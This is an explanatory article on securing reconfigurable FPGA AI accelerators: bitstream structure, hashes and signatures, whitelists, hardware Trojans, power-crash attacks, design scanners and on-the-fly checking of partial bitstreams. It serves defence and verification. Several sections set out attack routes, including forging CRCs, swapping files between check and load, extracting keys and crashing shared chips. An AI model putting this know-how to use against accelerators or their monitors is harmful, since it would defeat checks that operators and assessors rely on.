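# Bitstream attestation and runtime monitoring of reconfigurable AI accelerators

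## Reconfigurable accelerators and the meaning of an unauthorised activation

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that takes its logic and wiring from a file its user loads after manufacture. Loading a different file changes the circuit itself, whereas an ordinary processor has a fixed circuit and only its software changes. Telecoms equipment, cars, radar systems and data centres all use FPGAs. Microsoft began speeding up its Bing search engine with them in 2014 and extended them to other work in its Azure cloud from 2018. An AI accelerator is hardware for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly matrix multiplication, and an FPGA becomes one when its user loads a suitable circuit.

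The flexibility costs a lot. Drimer (2009), in *Security for volatile FPGAs*, cites a 2006 estimate that an FPGA needs about forty times the area of a custom chip for the same function, runs three times slower and uses twelve times the dynamic power. Manufacturers now build many fixed parts into the chip alongside the programmable ones; *Research on the Security of SRAM-Based FPGAs* (2025), a review of the field, lists arithmetic blocks, embedded processors and tensor units among them. The programmable part is still what matters for security, because whoever controls it can change what the hardware is as well as what it runs. (GPUs have no bitstream, so an attacker there has to go after firmware and software instead.)

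### From a file to a working circuit

The programmable logic, memory blocks and wiring of an FPGA make up its fabric. The basic part is the lookup table, a tiny memory that acts as a logic gate. A table with two inputs holds four bits, one for each input combination 00, 01, 10 and 11. The contents 0001 make it an AND gate and 0111 make it an OR gate, so flipping two stored bits changes one gate into the other. Tables on current chips commonly have six inputs and hold 64 bits. The fabric also has flip-flops next to the tables, which each hold one bit from one clock tick to the next, and larger memory blocks, which can hold data such as a tile of a network's weights. Wires run between all of these parts, with programmable switches where the wires meet.

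To multiply two matrices, $C = AB$, the chip has to compute $C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$ for every row $i$ and column $j$. A designer can lay out a grid of small units, each of which multiplies one entry of $A$ by one entry of $B$ on every tick, adds the product to a running sum and passes the two entries to its neighbours. A 16 by 16 grid does 256 multiplications per tick. Control logic with a handful of registers surrounds the grid. The host (the server that holds the accelerator card) writes the memory addresses of $A$, $B$ and $C$ into those registers, then the matrix sizes, then a start command. A job is one such unit of work, with its addresses, sizes and start command.

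Configuration memory holds every choice the designer made. According to AMD's *Configuration Frames* (2025), it sets the lookup tables, the signal routing and the voltage standards of the pins. It is divided into frames, the smallest addressable pieces, and every read or write acts on whole frames. The bitstream is the file of commands and data that fills them. AMD's *UltraScale Architecture Configuration* (2023) gives the frame size on UltraScale+ chips as 93 words of 32 bits. It lists 215,460 frames and a bitstream of about 641 million bits (80 megabytes) for the VU9P, a large model made of three dies, and 8,244 frames and about 3 megabytes for the small AU7P. An uncompressed bitstream for a given chip is the same length however much logic the design uses, so its size can't be used to infer what the circuit does.

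The chip's configuration memory is volatile, so after each loss of power the bitstream must be loaded again from flash memory on the board or from the host. Drimer describes four parts of a typical bitstream: a header of commands, the configuration payload, a footer that includes an integrity check, and a start-up sequence that sets the new circuit running. The configuration logic, a non-programmable part of the chip, processes all four.

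A full bitstream configures the whole chip, while a partial bitstream rewrites one reconfigurable region as the static region, the part that stays fixed during operation, keeps running. An operator can therefore replace only the matrix multiplier and keep the memory and network connections running. In a worked example by AMD-Xilinx, *Dynamic Function eXchange (DFX)*, the designer reserves two reconfigurable regions and prepares four circuits for each, which yields one full bitstream and eight partial ones.

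The chip can also reconfigure itself. An internal configuration access port connects the fabric to the configuration logic, and a circuit with access to this port can write new frames or read existing ones back (readback). AMD also lists a port that lets the host write frames over PCI Express, the bus between server and card, but not read them back. It lists JTAG as well, the connector that engineers use for testing and debugging, which is available whatever configuration mode the board selects.

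A monitor in the static region needs the internal port to inspect the frames, but any other circuit that gains a connection to the port could rewrite the monitor. Encrypting the start-up bitstream doesn't prevent this, since AMD states that the port accepts unencrypted partial bitstreams even on a chip that started from an encrypted one.

### Checksums, digests, keys and nonces

The integrity check in a bitstream's footer is a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. The software treats the file's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial $M(x)$, divides it by a published polynomial $G(x)$ and appends the remainder. The chip repeats the division and compares the remainders. With a 32-bit remainder, the check misses random damage about once in four billion cases. That is low enough for the check's purpose, which Drimer says is to stop a file corrupted in transit from being activated and causing short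 circuits.

Deliberate changes are another matter. Nothing in the calculation is secret, so an attacker can edit the file and compute a fresh remainder. Suppose the stored remainder is out of reach. The arithmetic is linear, and adding any multiple of $G$ to the file leaves the result alone:

$$(M + QG) \bmod G = M \bmod G$$

So the attacker can flip the bits that matter and then adjust 32 bits in an unused part of the file until the remainder matches again. This is why Drimer rejects linear codes as protection for bitstreams.

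A cryptographic hash function also turns a file of any length into a short fixed-length output, the digest, but it has no known structure that a forger could exploit. For a good 256-bit hash, finding a second file with the same digest as a given one takes around $2^{256}$ attempts. Finding any two files that share a digest takes around $2^{128}$. This lower figure applies when one supplier writes both files and plans to show the reviewer the harmless one.

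A digest contains no secret, though. Someone who can replace both the bitstream and the reference digest passes the check. The reference has to sit where the attacker can't write, or else it needs a key behind it:

- A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from the data and a secret key. The checker needs the same key, so anyone who extracts it from the checking device can forge tags.
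- A digital signature uses two keys. The private one signs and the public one verifies, and a chip in the field needs only the public one.

Encryption alone does not guarantee that a bitstream is authentic, because in some encryption modes an attacker can alter the contents without reading them. In counter mode, for instance, flipping a bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted one, so an attacker who knows the bitstream's layout could change a lookup table. Drimer argues that authenticity often matters more than secrecy, and gives the example of a bank's security module. A thief who reads the module's bitstream learns how it works, but one who can load a modified bitstream could watch and control all the traffic, including card PINs.

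Keys don't stop replay, because a recorded message with a valid signature stays valid. A dishonest operator could answer today's inspection with last month's clean report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number $n$ that is used only once. The device signs $n$ together with its report, and the verifier rejects any report with the wrong number.

All of this depends on a root of trust, which is the hardware, firmware and keys that every later check assumes to be sound. The owner of an AMD UltraScale chip, for example, can burn a SHA-3 digest of a public key into 384 one-time fuses. The bitstream carries the public key and an RSA signature, and the chip checks the signature before it lets the design run. The trusted parts are the fuses, the configuration logic, the signature engine and whoever holds the private key. However, AMD does not support this signature check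 together with partial reconfiguration. The check can authenticate the full bitstream at start-up, but a builder who wants signatures on individual region swaps has to put a checker in the static region and trust that checker too.

### Three events that count as unauthorised

A whitelist records which circuits may occupy each region and the connections each may use. Even if an operator has approved one matrix multiplier for a region and added its digest to the whitelist, three things can still go wrong.

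Someone might load an unapproved circuit that multiplies matrices correctly but also copies the weights to a memory area that an outsider can read. Users would notice nothing because the results are right. Digests catch this case because the circuit's frames differ from the approved ones. The checks are a comparison during loading, repeated readback during operation, and attestation, which is a signed or keyed report that shows an outside verifier what configuration the device holds.

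An activation can also be unauthorised because someone starts an unapproved job on the approved circuit. For example, the host could write the address of another customer's weights into the register for $B$ and issue the start command. The circuit is unchanged, so its digest still matches. The check therefore has to cover the job's addresses and sizes, and require proof that someone entitled to request the job did so.

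In the third case, dormant logic inside the approved circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, becomes active. For example, a comparator in the multiplier might check incoming data for one particular 64-bit value and flip the sign of every result when that value appears. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find it, because at a billion random values a second the average wait for a hit is about 585 years. The digest doesn't reveal it either, because the comparator was already there when the reviewer computed the digest. *Research on the Security of SRAM-Based FPGAs* describes public collections of such Trojans, some with a single rare trigger and others with a trigger spread over several signals that each behave normally. It also cites Trojans for FPGA neural-network accelerators that cause wrong outputs or a large loss of accuracy once active. The remaining defences are review before approval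 and side-channel guards, which are circuits that use physical signals such as voltage or timing to detect activity or limit its leakage between regions.

Whether a change counts as an unapproved circuit or hidden logic depends on when it was made. If an attacker adds a Trojan to a bitstream after approval, the digest changes and the whitelist check blocks it. But if a supplier added the Trojan before approval, the whitelisted digest was computed with the Trojan already in the bitstream, so the check passes.

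"Activation" has an unrelated meaning in machine learning. A layer of a neural network computes something like $y = f(Wx + b)$, and researchers call the intermediate values $y$ the network's activations. An unauthorised activation in the hardware sense is an event on the chip, and a harmful model can run without causing one if it is a properly authorised job on an approved circuit. No check on bitstreams or jobs would flag it. The two senses can be connected, since a Trojan's trigger could be a particular pattern of activation values passing through the multiplier.

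### Who could cause them

The table gives the most direct route for each likely adversary.

| Adversary | Unapproved circuit | Unapproved job | Hidden logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised host software | Sends a partial bitstream over PCI Express | Writes its own addresses and start command | Supplies the trigger value as input data |
| Another tenant of the same chip | Submits a circuit that differs from the approved one | Requests work on someone else's memory | Hides it in a circuit submitted for approval |
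| Supplier of designs or tools | Ships an altered file after approval | Has no direct route once the chip is in use | Builds it in before approval |
| Person with physical access | Replaces the flash memory or connects to JTAG | Injects commands on the board's connections | Triggers it through voltage or temperature |

Host software has the most control in practice because it normally handles both bitstreams and jobs. A tenant has less control but is closer to the victim. *Research on the Security of SRAM-Based FPGAs* cites experiments in which logic in the fabric caused voltage drops that disturbed an embedded processor on the same chip, and others in which an FPGA spied on a CPU through a shared cache. A tenant's circuit can do that sort of harm without changing its frames, so a whitelist that only compares digests would not stop it.

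Suppliers are harder to deal with. The same review describes two attacks that altered a design through the intermediate files of commercial design tools, Xilinx's ISE and Altera's Quartus. Reading the source code would not have revealed the change, and a digest of the finished bitstream would have matched the corrupted circuit without showing that it was corrupted. Drimer traces the problem back to Ken Thompson's argument that inspecting source code cannot protect a user from a malicious compiler.

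An attacker with physical access can try to extract the keys. *Research on the Security of SRAM-Based FPGAs* reports that researchers broke the bitstream decryption of a Xilinx chip in 2011 by side-channel analysis, and that of three later Xilinx generations in 2016 by measuring electromagnetic emissions. If one secret key both decrypts and authenticates bitstreams, as in the AES-GCM scheme on AMD's UltraScale chips, an attacker who stole it could produce bitstreams that the chip accepts as genuine. RSA signatures resist this attack better because the signing key is not on the chip. Drimer adds that radiation can flip configuration bits directly, though an attacker would have to aim it precisely and consistently.

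When an outside body wants proof of what an accelerator is doing, the party under inspection is the machine's owner, who controls the host, physically possesses the hardware and chooses the suppliers. The assessor should therefore assume that the cases in the first, third and fourth rows of the table can happen together.

The table omits the chip's manufacturer and foundry because they sit beneath the root of trust, where none of these checks reaches. Drimer says that a targeted Trojan is difficult because a foundry doesn't know where a general-purpose chip will end up, and that a worried buyer can mix batches or foundries. These protections fail if the chip's designers put the same malicious circuit in every unit. *Research on the Security of SRAM-Based FPGAs* reports that few studies include the manufacturer among the possible attackers.

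## Deciding which regions and circuits go on the whitelist

Before an operator can whitelist a circuit, someone has to decide where on the chip it may sit and what it can reach from there. Designers call the resulting map of the fabric a floor plan. The static region should hold anything that several circuits share or that a circuit could use to get out of its own region. That means the PCI Express connection to the host, the controllers for external memory, the clock generators, the internal configuration port and the monitor. *Meta-Scanner*, by Nassar, Krautter and colleagues, describes much the same split for cloud FPGAs that several customers (tenants) share. It adds that Amazon already keeps such controllers in a static part on the FPGAs it rents to one customer at a time.

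### Drawing the boundaries

Region boundaries have to follow frame boundaries because the chip writes whole frames. If two regions shared a frame, loading a circuit into one would rewrite part of the other. A partial bitstream normally covers every logic cell in its region, so no logic from the previous circuit remains after a swap.

Each region reaches external memory through a port in the static region, which compares every address with a permitted range before passing the request on. A matrix multiplier might get 1 GiB for reading weights and inputs and another 256 MiB for writing results. The port blocks any write outside the 256 MiB.

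The static region should also generate each region's clock and be able to stop it. Stopping the clock freezes an ordinary circuit, but Nassar and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop an attack circuit that generates its own clock. A loop of gates that feeds its inverted output back to its input will oscillate with no outside signal, so reviewers have to look for such loops before approving a circuit.

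Signals between a reconfigurable region and the static region should cross at fixed points, so that every circuit approved for the reconfigurable region fits the same connections. The static region should hold those signals at safe values during a swap, since a half-loaded circuit can output anything. Some of the static region's own wires also run through reconfigurable regions, so even a blank bitstream, which empties a region, contains this wiring. A change to the static region can therefore alter the digest of every circuit on the whitelist, even if the circuits themselves haven't changed. A tampered partial bitstream could also cut or tap a static wire, so the loader has to guard against that.

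Power is harder to divide between regions because they all draw on the same supply network, whatever the floor plan. A circuit that switches a lot of logic at once lowers the voltage in every region. Nassar and colleagues measured how much of a ZCU102 board's FPGA an attacker needs to crash the whole chip. They built their attack circuits by lightly modifying ordinary modules for AES and DES encryption, SHA hashing and Reed-Solomon error correction.

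| Attack circuit | Share of the chip's lookup tables | Time to crash |
|---|---|---|
| AES | 18.5% | 12 µs |
| SHA | 21.9% | 34 µs |
| DES | 27.0% | 90 µs |
| Reed-Solomon | 38.7% | 167 µs |
| SHA and DES in separate regions | 14.6% + 18.0% | 60 µs |
| AES beside a large harmless circuit | 13.9% + 34.0% | over 2 minutes |

### Few large regions or many small ones

Every single-region attack in the table needs more than 15% of the fabric but would fit in half of it, so small regions limit what one tenant can do alone. They don't stop two tenants who cooperate, or one whose neighbour happens to draw a lot of power. The percentages are the minimum for these circuits on one board, and a better-designed attack might need less.

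Small regions are quicker to load and hash. On the VU9P chip, a region covering half the fabric has roughly 108,000 frames (40 megabytes), while one covering 15% has roughly 32,000 (12 megabytes). However, every region needs its own memory port, address check and clock control, which take up fabric. A large circuit may not fit in a small region, and a circuit in one region can't use spare space in another.

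The whitelist also gets longer. A circuit approved for four regions needs four bitstreams and four digests, because its position and the static wiring around it differ in each region. Nassar and colleagues used six floor plans with 24 regions in total, so twenty circuits approved for all of those regions would need 480 entries.

One or two large regions are probably better for an accelerator that runs one organisation's neural networks, because there are fewer boundaries to defend and no other tenants on the chip. A cloud provider has more reason to use small regions. One floor plan in *Meta-Scanner* is a compromise, with one region covering about half the fabric and three covering about 15% each.

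### What an entry contains

Here is an invented entry for a matrix multiplier on the VU9P.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Region | R2 |
| Frame range | 40,001 to 72,300 in loading order (32,300 frames) |
| Digest | SHA-256, 9f2c…41b7 |
| Version | Multiplier 2.3, built for static region 1.7 |
| Permitted bus addresses | Read 0x00000000–0x3FFFFFFF, write 0x40000000–0x4FFFFFFF |
| Approver | Two named reviewers, both signatures required |
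| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |

The digest identifies the contents of the frames, and the frame range specifies where they may be loaded. Without the range, someone could load the right data in the wrong place. The digest in this example leaves out the file's header because design tools often put timestamps there. But the header also carries commands for the configuration logic, so the loader should replace the supplier's header with its own.

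An expiry date forces a new review, which is useful because researchers keep finding new kinds of attack circuit. The monitor needs a trustworthy source of time to enforce it, and it can't rely on the host's clock. A simpler safeguard is to number each edition of the whitelist and have the monitor reject any edition older than the newest it has seen. Otherwise an attacker could replay last year's list and load a circuit that the reviewers have since withdrawn. (The monitor has to keep that number somewhere that survives a loss of power.)

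### Why a rebuilt circuit has a new digest

Design tools turn source code into a bitstream in several steps. Synthesis converts the code into a netlist, which is a list of gates, flip-flops and the connections between them. Placement gives each gate and flip-flop a position on the chip, and routing chooses the wires that connect them. Many arrangements work, and the tools search for a good one. A new tool version, a different setting or a small edit elsewhere in the design can produce another arrangement of the same logic.

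For example, suppose a single lookup table computes "$a$ and not $b$". With $a$ on the first input and $b$ on the second, the table holds 0010. If the tool swaps the two wires, the table holds 0100 and the circuit does the same thing. But the digest changes, so the whitelist rejects the new file, and no one can tell from the digests alone whether it is a harmless rebuild or a Trojan.

A reproducible build would help here, because it always gives the same bitstream from the same source, tools and settings. *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency for FPGAs in defence systems, explains how to check for this. A team buys the design software twice, in independent purchases, and two administrators install the copies on separate computers. Each computer then builds the design with the same source code, scripts, tool version and settings. The resulting files should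 match except for header details such as timestamps, and any other mismatch suggests that someone has modified one copy of the software. Comparing the intermediate files shows at which step the builds diverged.

An assessor who repeats the build can link the digest on the whitelist to source code they have read. A new tool version will give a new digest, so the operator still needs a new entry. If the vendor's official tool release is malicious, both builds will produce the same bad file.

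### Approving a circuit

A matching digest shows that the circuit is the approved one, but not that the approval was right. If reviewers miss a Trojan, detecting it in the running circuit is a separate and harder task, so the review before listing is very important.

The NSA guidance can be condensed into a procedure:

1. Accept bought-in designs only as readable source code, check them against a hash signed by the supplier, and examine them for malicious functions.
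2. Check the design software against the vendor's signed hashes, turn off automatic updates and run it on protected computers.
3. Have someone other than the author review the code. Every function should trace back to a written requirement, and anything left over has to go.
4. Test the design, and record which parts of the code the tests never reached and why.
5. Build it twice and compare the results, then check that the output is logically equivalent to the source.
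6. Keep the final file and its digest in isolated storage that nobody can open alone, and compare the digest again before deployment.

The equivalence check in step 5 looks for logic that the design tools added or changed, and checks device settings outside the circuit, such as whether the JTAG connector stays enabled. NSA recommends comparing the source with the placed netlist, and with the bitstream itself where commercial tools allow it, but admits technical difficulties with FPGA data. Simulation cannot replace this check. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) showed that a third-party accelerator tool's own checks can pass a circuit that misbehaves.

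This procedure belongs to the lowest of the NSA's levels of assurance, which covers attackers with public technology, little money and a single point of access. At the next level up, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023) describes attackers who may be a large team or an insider with a security clearance. At that level, two cleared people review each purchased design, and equivalence checking is used to defend against a design suite that someone has corrupted at the vendor.

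Two of the NSA's rules affect how an operator maintains the whitelist. A changed version of a purchased design needs a new review, even if the previous version passed at a higher level, and a team can't rely on a review that the supplier commissioned from somebody else. The guidance also warns that weaker authentication of partial bitstreams is a general problem, not limited to AMD's chips.

An outside assessor can't rely on the accelerator's owner to follow this procedure honestly, so they would have to read the source, obtain the tools and repeat the build independently.

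### Checking the finished bitstream

Design tools also run design-rule checks for problems such as short circuits and loops of gates. Schmidt, Wilford and colleagues write in *Bitstream Assurance Checking Engine for Undocumented Functionality (BRACE)* that FPGA vendors mostly enforce their rules in this software rather than in the silicon, because extra checking circuits take up chip area. Someone who edits a bitstream by hand can therefore bypass the rules, so a reviewer should check the finished file as well as the design it supposedly came from.

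BRACE, a tool from the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, helps with one part of deciding what to whitelist by finding undocumented settings in a bitstream. The fixed blocks on an FPGA, such as arithmetic units and clock managers, have settings that the user guide doesn't mention. Some are for factory self-tests, and others belong to unreleased or faulty features. BRACE has a database that links these blocks' settings to bits in the bitstream, and its checker reports any undocumented ones it finds in a file. In one sample report, it found one such bit in an arithmetic block and another in the block that measures voltages.

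Some settings can change during operation through a block's control inputs, so checking the file isn't enough for them. BRACE adds small wrapper circuits around the blocks to filter out forbidden values and raise an alarm. The design tools might remove the wrappers as unnecessary logic, so BRACE also checks that they are still in the final bitstream. Schmidt and colleagues say the checks take seconds to minutes. When they described BRACE in 2022, it was a prototype that had not yet been validated, so there are no detection rates to judge it by.

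### A scanner for power attacks

Nassar and colleagues built a classifier that predicts, before a circuit is loaded, whether it could crash the chip by drawing too much power. The classifier doesn't need to reconstruct the netlist. They made 475 designs from 26 basic ones, and 38% of the 475 were malicious. Of the 475, 120 were RED (attacks that nobody should load), 177 were YELLOW (designs that could cause a crash in combination with another, whether or not they were meant to do harm), and the rest were GREEN (harmless).

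The classifier uses five features. One is the design tool's power estimate and the other four come from counting frames. If a region has $L$ frames, of which $N_b$ match the blank bitstream and $N_u$ have contents that appear only once, then

$$\text{utilisation} = L - N_b, \qquad \text{repetition} = L - (N_u + N_b)$$

A region of 1,000 frames, of which 400 are blank and 100 are unique, has a utilisation of 600 (1,000 minus 400) and a repetition of 500 (600 minus 100). High repetition is suspicious because early power attacks used thousands of identical oscillators.

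The other two frame features measure how unevenly the contents repeat, and they help when an attacker hides the oscillators among ordinary logic. The first divides the average number of times a pattern occurs by the largest count. Suppose the 500 repeated frames consist of five patterns that occur 100 times each. Together with the 100 frames that don't repeat, that makes 105 patterns, which occur 5.7 times on average, so the feature is 5.7/100, or 0.057. If all 600 non-blank frames were different, it would be 1. The last feature divides the standard deviation of the counts by the largest count.

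A random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) combines the features. Nassar and colleagues trained it on 90% of the designs and tested it on the rest, repeated this ten times, and found a mean accuracy of 97.9%.

| Class | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 99.0% | 97.9% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| YELLOW | 96.9% | 97.8% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| RED | 97.7% | 98.5% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

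Recall is the share of a class that the scanner recognises, and precision is the share of its labels that are correct. (The RED figures are slightly inconsistent, since 98.5% recall implies that it missed 1.5% of attacks, not 2.1%.) Scanning takes under two seconds, while placing and routing the design takes 27 minutes. Six earlier scanners would score between 70.9% and 84.0% on the same designs, even if each caught everything its makers claim.

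These error rates come from a laboratory collection in which a quarter of the designs were RED. If only one submission in 1,000 were an attack, then out of 100,000 submissions the scanner would correctly flag about 98 and wrongly flag about 800, so only about one flag in nine would be genuine. That many false alarms would be tolerable if a flag led to a closer look, but less so if it led to an automatic ban.

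Unfamiliar attacks are a bigger problem. When Nassar and colleagues left one basic design at a time out of the training data, recall stayed close to 100% for many of them, but it was very low for attacks built only from memory blocks or latches and also poor for the Reed-Solomon attack. An operator would have to retrain the scanner as new attacks appear, which takes about two minutes once examples are available. The scanner also checks only for power attacks, so it isn't designed to catch a Trojan that leaks weights or corrupts results without drawing much power.

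Approving circuits individually isn't always enough. Nassar and colleagues would allow at most one YELLOW design on a chip at a time, because the fastest runtime defence has to know in advance which region to shut down. An operator who follows this rule needs to add a risk class to each whitelist entry and check it against the circuits already running.

### When the customer won't reveal the design

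Zeitouni notes in *Secure FPGA Multi-Tenancy in the Cloud* (2021) that a scanner needs the unencrypted configuration. A customer may regard that configuration as a trade secret. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) lists protecting customers' designs and delivering their bitstreams privately among the questions that earlier work had not addressed.

One option is to check the customer's design for the cloud provider without letting the provider see it. In *Trusted Configuration in Cloud FPGAs* (2021), Zeitouni, Vliegen and colleagues run the checks on a machine with Intel SGX, a processor feature that creates an enclave, an area of memory that the machine's owner can't read. The system also includes a small trusted circuit on the FPGA, called a shell, which takes up less than 1% of the chip on a Xilinx VCU118 board.

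Panoff, Ahmed and colleagues report in *A Tenant Side Compilation Solution for Cloud FPGA Deployment* (2023) that compilation takes 3.21 times as long as usual. They also object that the FPGA's manufacturer must take an active part and that the checks cover only the final bitstream. They were proposing a rival system, so their comparison deserves some caution.

That system is DS+DLD, short for DecryptStrapper and Dually Leveraged Deployment. The customer compiles the design on their own computer, using software from the provider that also runs the provider's checks. The difficulty is to stop the customer from sending a clean report with a different bitstream. Let $B$ be the bitstream, $r$ the string of check results and $h$ a hash function. The software computes

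$$S = h(r) \oplus h(B)$$

and encrypts $S$ so that only the provider can read it. The symbol $\oplus$ means exclusive-or, an operation that cancels out when applied twice with the same value. The provider knows the results $r^*$ that an acceptable design should give, and computes

$$\hat{h} = S \oplus h(r^*)$$

If $r = r^*$, the two hashes of the results cancel and $\hat{h}$ is the digest of the bitstream, but even one differing result makes $\hat{h}$ useless. The software has encrypted the bitstream with $h(B)$ as the key, and then again with a nonce that the provider doesn't have. The provider passes $\hat{h}$ and the encrypted file to a root of trust on the FPGA, which decrypts the bitstream, hashes it and loads the circuit only if the digest equals $\hat{h}$. The provider never sees the design but gets a digest that could be used directly in a whitelist entry.

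The protocol's weak point is $r^*$, because a customer who discovers it can compute $h(r^*) \oplus h(M)$ for a malicious bitstream $M$ and get it accepted. Panoff and colleagues therefore keep the rules secret and include some that a good design should fail, so that the expected answer isn't all passes. Having a single expected answer also makes the protocol inflexible, because a rule that some harmless designs pass and others fail would block one group or the other.

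DS+DLD also needs a root of trust on the customer's computer and another permanently installed in hardware on the cloud FPGA. Panoff and colleagues estimate that it would be 1.06 to 3 times faster than the enclave-based shell when compilation time is included, but they added up the expected times of the cryptographic operations and did not time a complete system. The root of trust on the FPGA has to block readback to keep the design secret, so if an operator also wants to hash the configuration during operation, that root of trust would have to do the hashing itself.

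## Checking a bitstream while it is being loaded

To enforce a whitelist entry, a loader must check where a partial bitstream writes and whether its contents are the approved ones. *On-the-fly attestation of reconfigurable hardware* (Chaves Fernandes, Kuzmanov and Sousa, 2008) presents a circuit that checks both while the data is on its way to the configuration port. The circuit targets the Virtex-II Pro, a Xilinx chip of the early 2000s. Bitstreams for AMD's current FPGAs have much the same structure, so most of the method also applies to them.

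### Following the packets

A bitstream for one of these chips is a series of packets. Each packet starts with a 32-bit header, which gives an operation (usually a write), a configuration register and the number of data words that follow. For example, the header 0x30002001 means "write one word to the frame address register", which sets where the next frame will go. Another register takes the frame data, and a third takes commands such as resetting the CRC or ending the load.

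The checker reads the headers to separate addresses, commands and frame data. When a packet sets the frame address, the checker compares it with the region's permitted range. That isn't enough by itself, because the chip moves on to the next address whenever it has received a full frame. In the invented whitelist entry for region R2, the last permitted frame is number 72,300. A bitstream could start there, which is allowed, and then supply two frames, so that the second overwrites frame 72,301 outside the region. The circuit therefore tracks the address throughout the load and aborts if a write would fall outside the permitted region. (Real frame addresses combine a block type, a row, a column and a position in the column, so a checker needs a table of the chip's layout to work out which address comes next.)

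The circuit also blocks commands that would disable the check. A command can do harm without writing any frames. On later AMD chips, for example, one command makes the whole chip reload from flash memory, which would erase the checker. Compressed bitstreams use another command to copy one frame to several addresses, and a checker that only counted data words would get the frame address wrong. A builder today should probably allow only the few commands that a partial bitstream needs, because a list of forbidden commands could easily omit a dangerous one.

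The address check takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on the digest, so it protects the monitor and the other regions even from a circuit that nobody has reviewed. It doesn't protect the static wiring that runs through the reconfigurable region, because a frame that cuts one of those wires has a permitted address.

Meanwhile, a SHA-256 core hashes the stream as it passes. If the whitelisted digest covers only the frames, as in the invented entry, the checker sends only frame data to the core and must check the commands against its own rules.

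### Keeping up with the port

The configuration port on the Virtex-II Pro takes 8 bits per clock tick. At 50 MHz that is 400 Mbit/s, so a configuration of 1.7 MB takes

$$\frac{1.7 \times 10^6 \times 8}{400 \times 10^6} = 0.034 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 34 ms. SHA-256 processes data in blocks of 512 bits, and the core needs 65 ticks per block. On the same 50 MHz clock it reaches

$$\frac{512}{65} \times 50 \approx 393 \text{ Mbit/s}$$

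which is slightly too slow. The shortfall is under 2%, but it accumulates, and by the end of a 1.7 MB load about 26 KB would be waiting for the core. The solution is to run the core on a faster clock behind a small buffer. It needs at least 50.8 MHz, so even 51 MHz would do. The check then adds almost nothing to the loading time.

The whole checker takes up less than 10% of a Virtex-II Pro 30, which has about 27,000 lookup tables. The VU9P has about 1.2 million, so a similar circuit would occupy a fraction of a percent of it.

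Newer AMD chips need a faster hash because their internal port is 32 bits wide and takes 3.2 Gbit/s at 100 MHz. The 65-tick core would need a clock of about 406 MHz to match that rate, which is difficult in programmable logic. SHA-3 with a 384-bit digest is better suited because it absorbs 832 bits in 24 rounds. A core that completes one round per tick therefore handles nearly 35 bits per tick and can run on the port's own clock. At 3.2 Gbit/s, the 12 MB partial bitstream for a region covering 15% of the VU9P would load in about 30 ms.

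### The digest comes too late

A hash function works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. If the blocks of the file are $B_1, \dots, B_n$, then

$$H_i = f(H_{i-1}, B_i)$$

and the digest is $H_n$. The checker can't know it until the last block has passed, and by then the port has already written the frames. The comparison can reveal that the circuit is unapproved but can't prevent it from reaching the configuration memory.

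According to AMD's *Partial BIT File Integrity* (2025), the chip also finds errors in a full bitstream only after loading it, but it then never starts the design, so the late detection matters less. During a partial load the chip is already running, so a corrupt partial bitstream can become active, and AMD warns that it could damage the chip if left operating for long. A partial bitstream also has no start-up sequence that the chip could withhold. According to AMD's *Downloading a Partial BIT File* (2025), it contains only a simplified header, the frame addresses and data, a final checksum, and a word that marks the end.

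#### Hash the file first

The most obvious remedy is to hash the whole file before sending any of it to the port, but the loader then has to keep the file somewhere between the check and the load. AMD's *Bitstream Authentication Using External Memory* (2025) points out that a bitstream is too large to hold inside the device, and that an adversary may have access to external memory. If the loader checks a file there and then reads it again to load it, the host could swap the file between the two reads. A partial bitstream might fit on the chip, but a 12 MB file would occupy more than a quarter of the VU9P's on-chip memory (about 43 MB), which an accelerator needs for weights. Hashing first also roughly doubles the loading time if the hash runs at the port's speed.

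*Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEID, a system for cloud FPGAs in which the device verifies the design provider's signature and an AES-GCM tag before it decrypts the bitstream and configures the fabric. The signature also covers the target device's identity, so a bitstream meant for one FPGA won't load on another. The cloud provider only relays encrypted files. Debnath and colleagues measured 191 ms for the complete decryption path in software on a ZC702 board, which is acceptable if a circuit stays in place for hours but too slow if the operator swaps circuits every second. SAEID cannot revoke an individual design provider's credentials, and its threat model excludes an attacker who physically extracts keys from the device.

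#### Keep the region disconnected

Another remedy is to load the frames but keep the region disconnected until the digest matches. Builders already need most of this hardware to hold the region's signals at safe values during a swap. AMD's *Decoupling Functionality* (2026) suggests an enable signal or a multiplexer on each output, and AMD also supplies a ready-made decoupler. For security, the builder has to tie the enable signal to the digest comparison, so that finishing the load isn't enough to connect the region. The region's clock and memory port should also stay off until the digest matches.

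This needs almost no memory or time, but the unapproved circuit is already on the chip, where it can draw power without any outside connection. A circuit that generates its own clock could start before loading finishes. The fastest power attack that Nassar and colleagues tested crashed its chip in 12 µs, while loading takes tens of milliseconds. Disconnecting the region also doesn't protect the static wires inside it. If a bad frame has altered one, AMD says the only completely safe way to recover is to load a new full bitstream, which resets the whole chip.

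#### Authenticate in blocks

The third remedy is to check the file in pieces small enough to hold on the chip. AMD's chips can already do this in a crude form, by testing a CRC for each frame and refusing to write a frame that fails. The rest of the chip keeps running while the system tries again. The per-frame CRCs make an uncompressed file 4–5% larger and don't work with compressed files. Like any CRC, they protect against transmission errors, such as those from a noisy radio link, but not against an attacker.

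AMD's *Software* (2025) describes a cryptographic version for the Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC, a chip that combines ordinary processors with an FPGA fabric. Its boot program divides the bitstream into blocks of 8 MB and handles each block as follows:

1. Copy 56 KB from external memory to on-chip memory, hash it and store the hash on the chip.
2. Repeat this until the whole block is done, then check the signature.
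3. Copy the first 56 KB from external memory again, hash it again and compare the result with the stored hash.
4. If they match, send those 56 KB to the configuration port and go on to the next piece.

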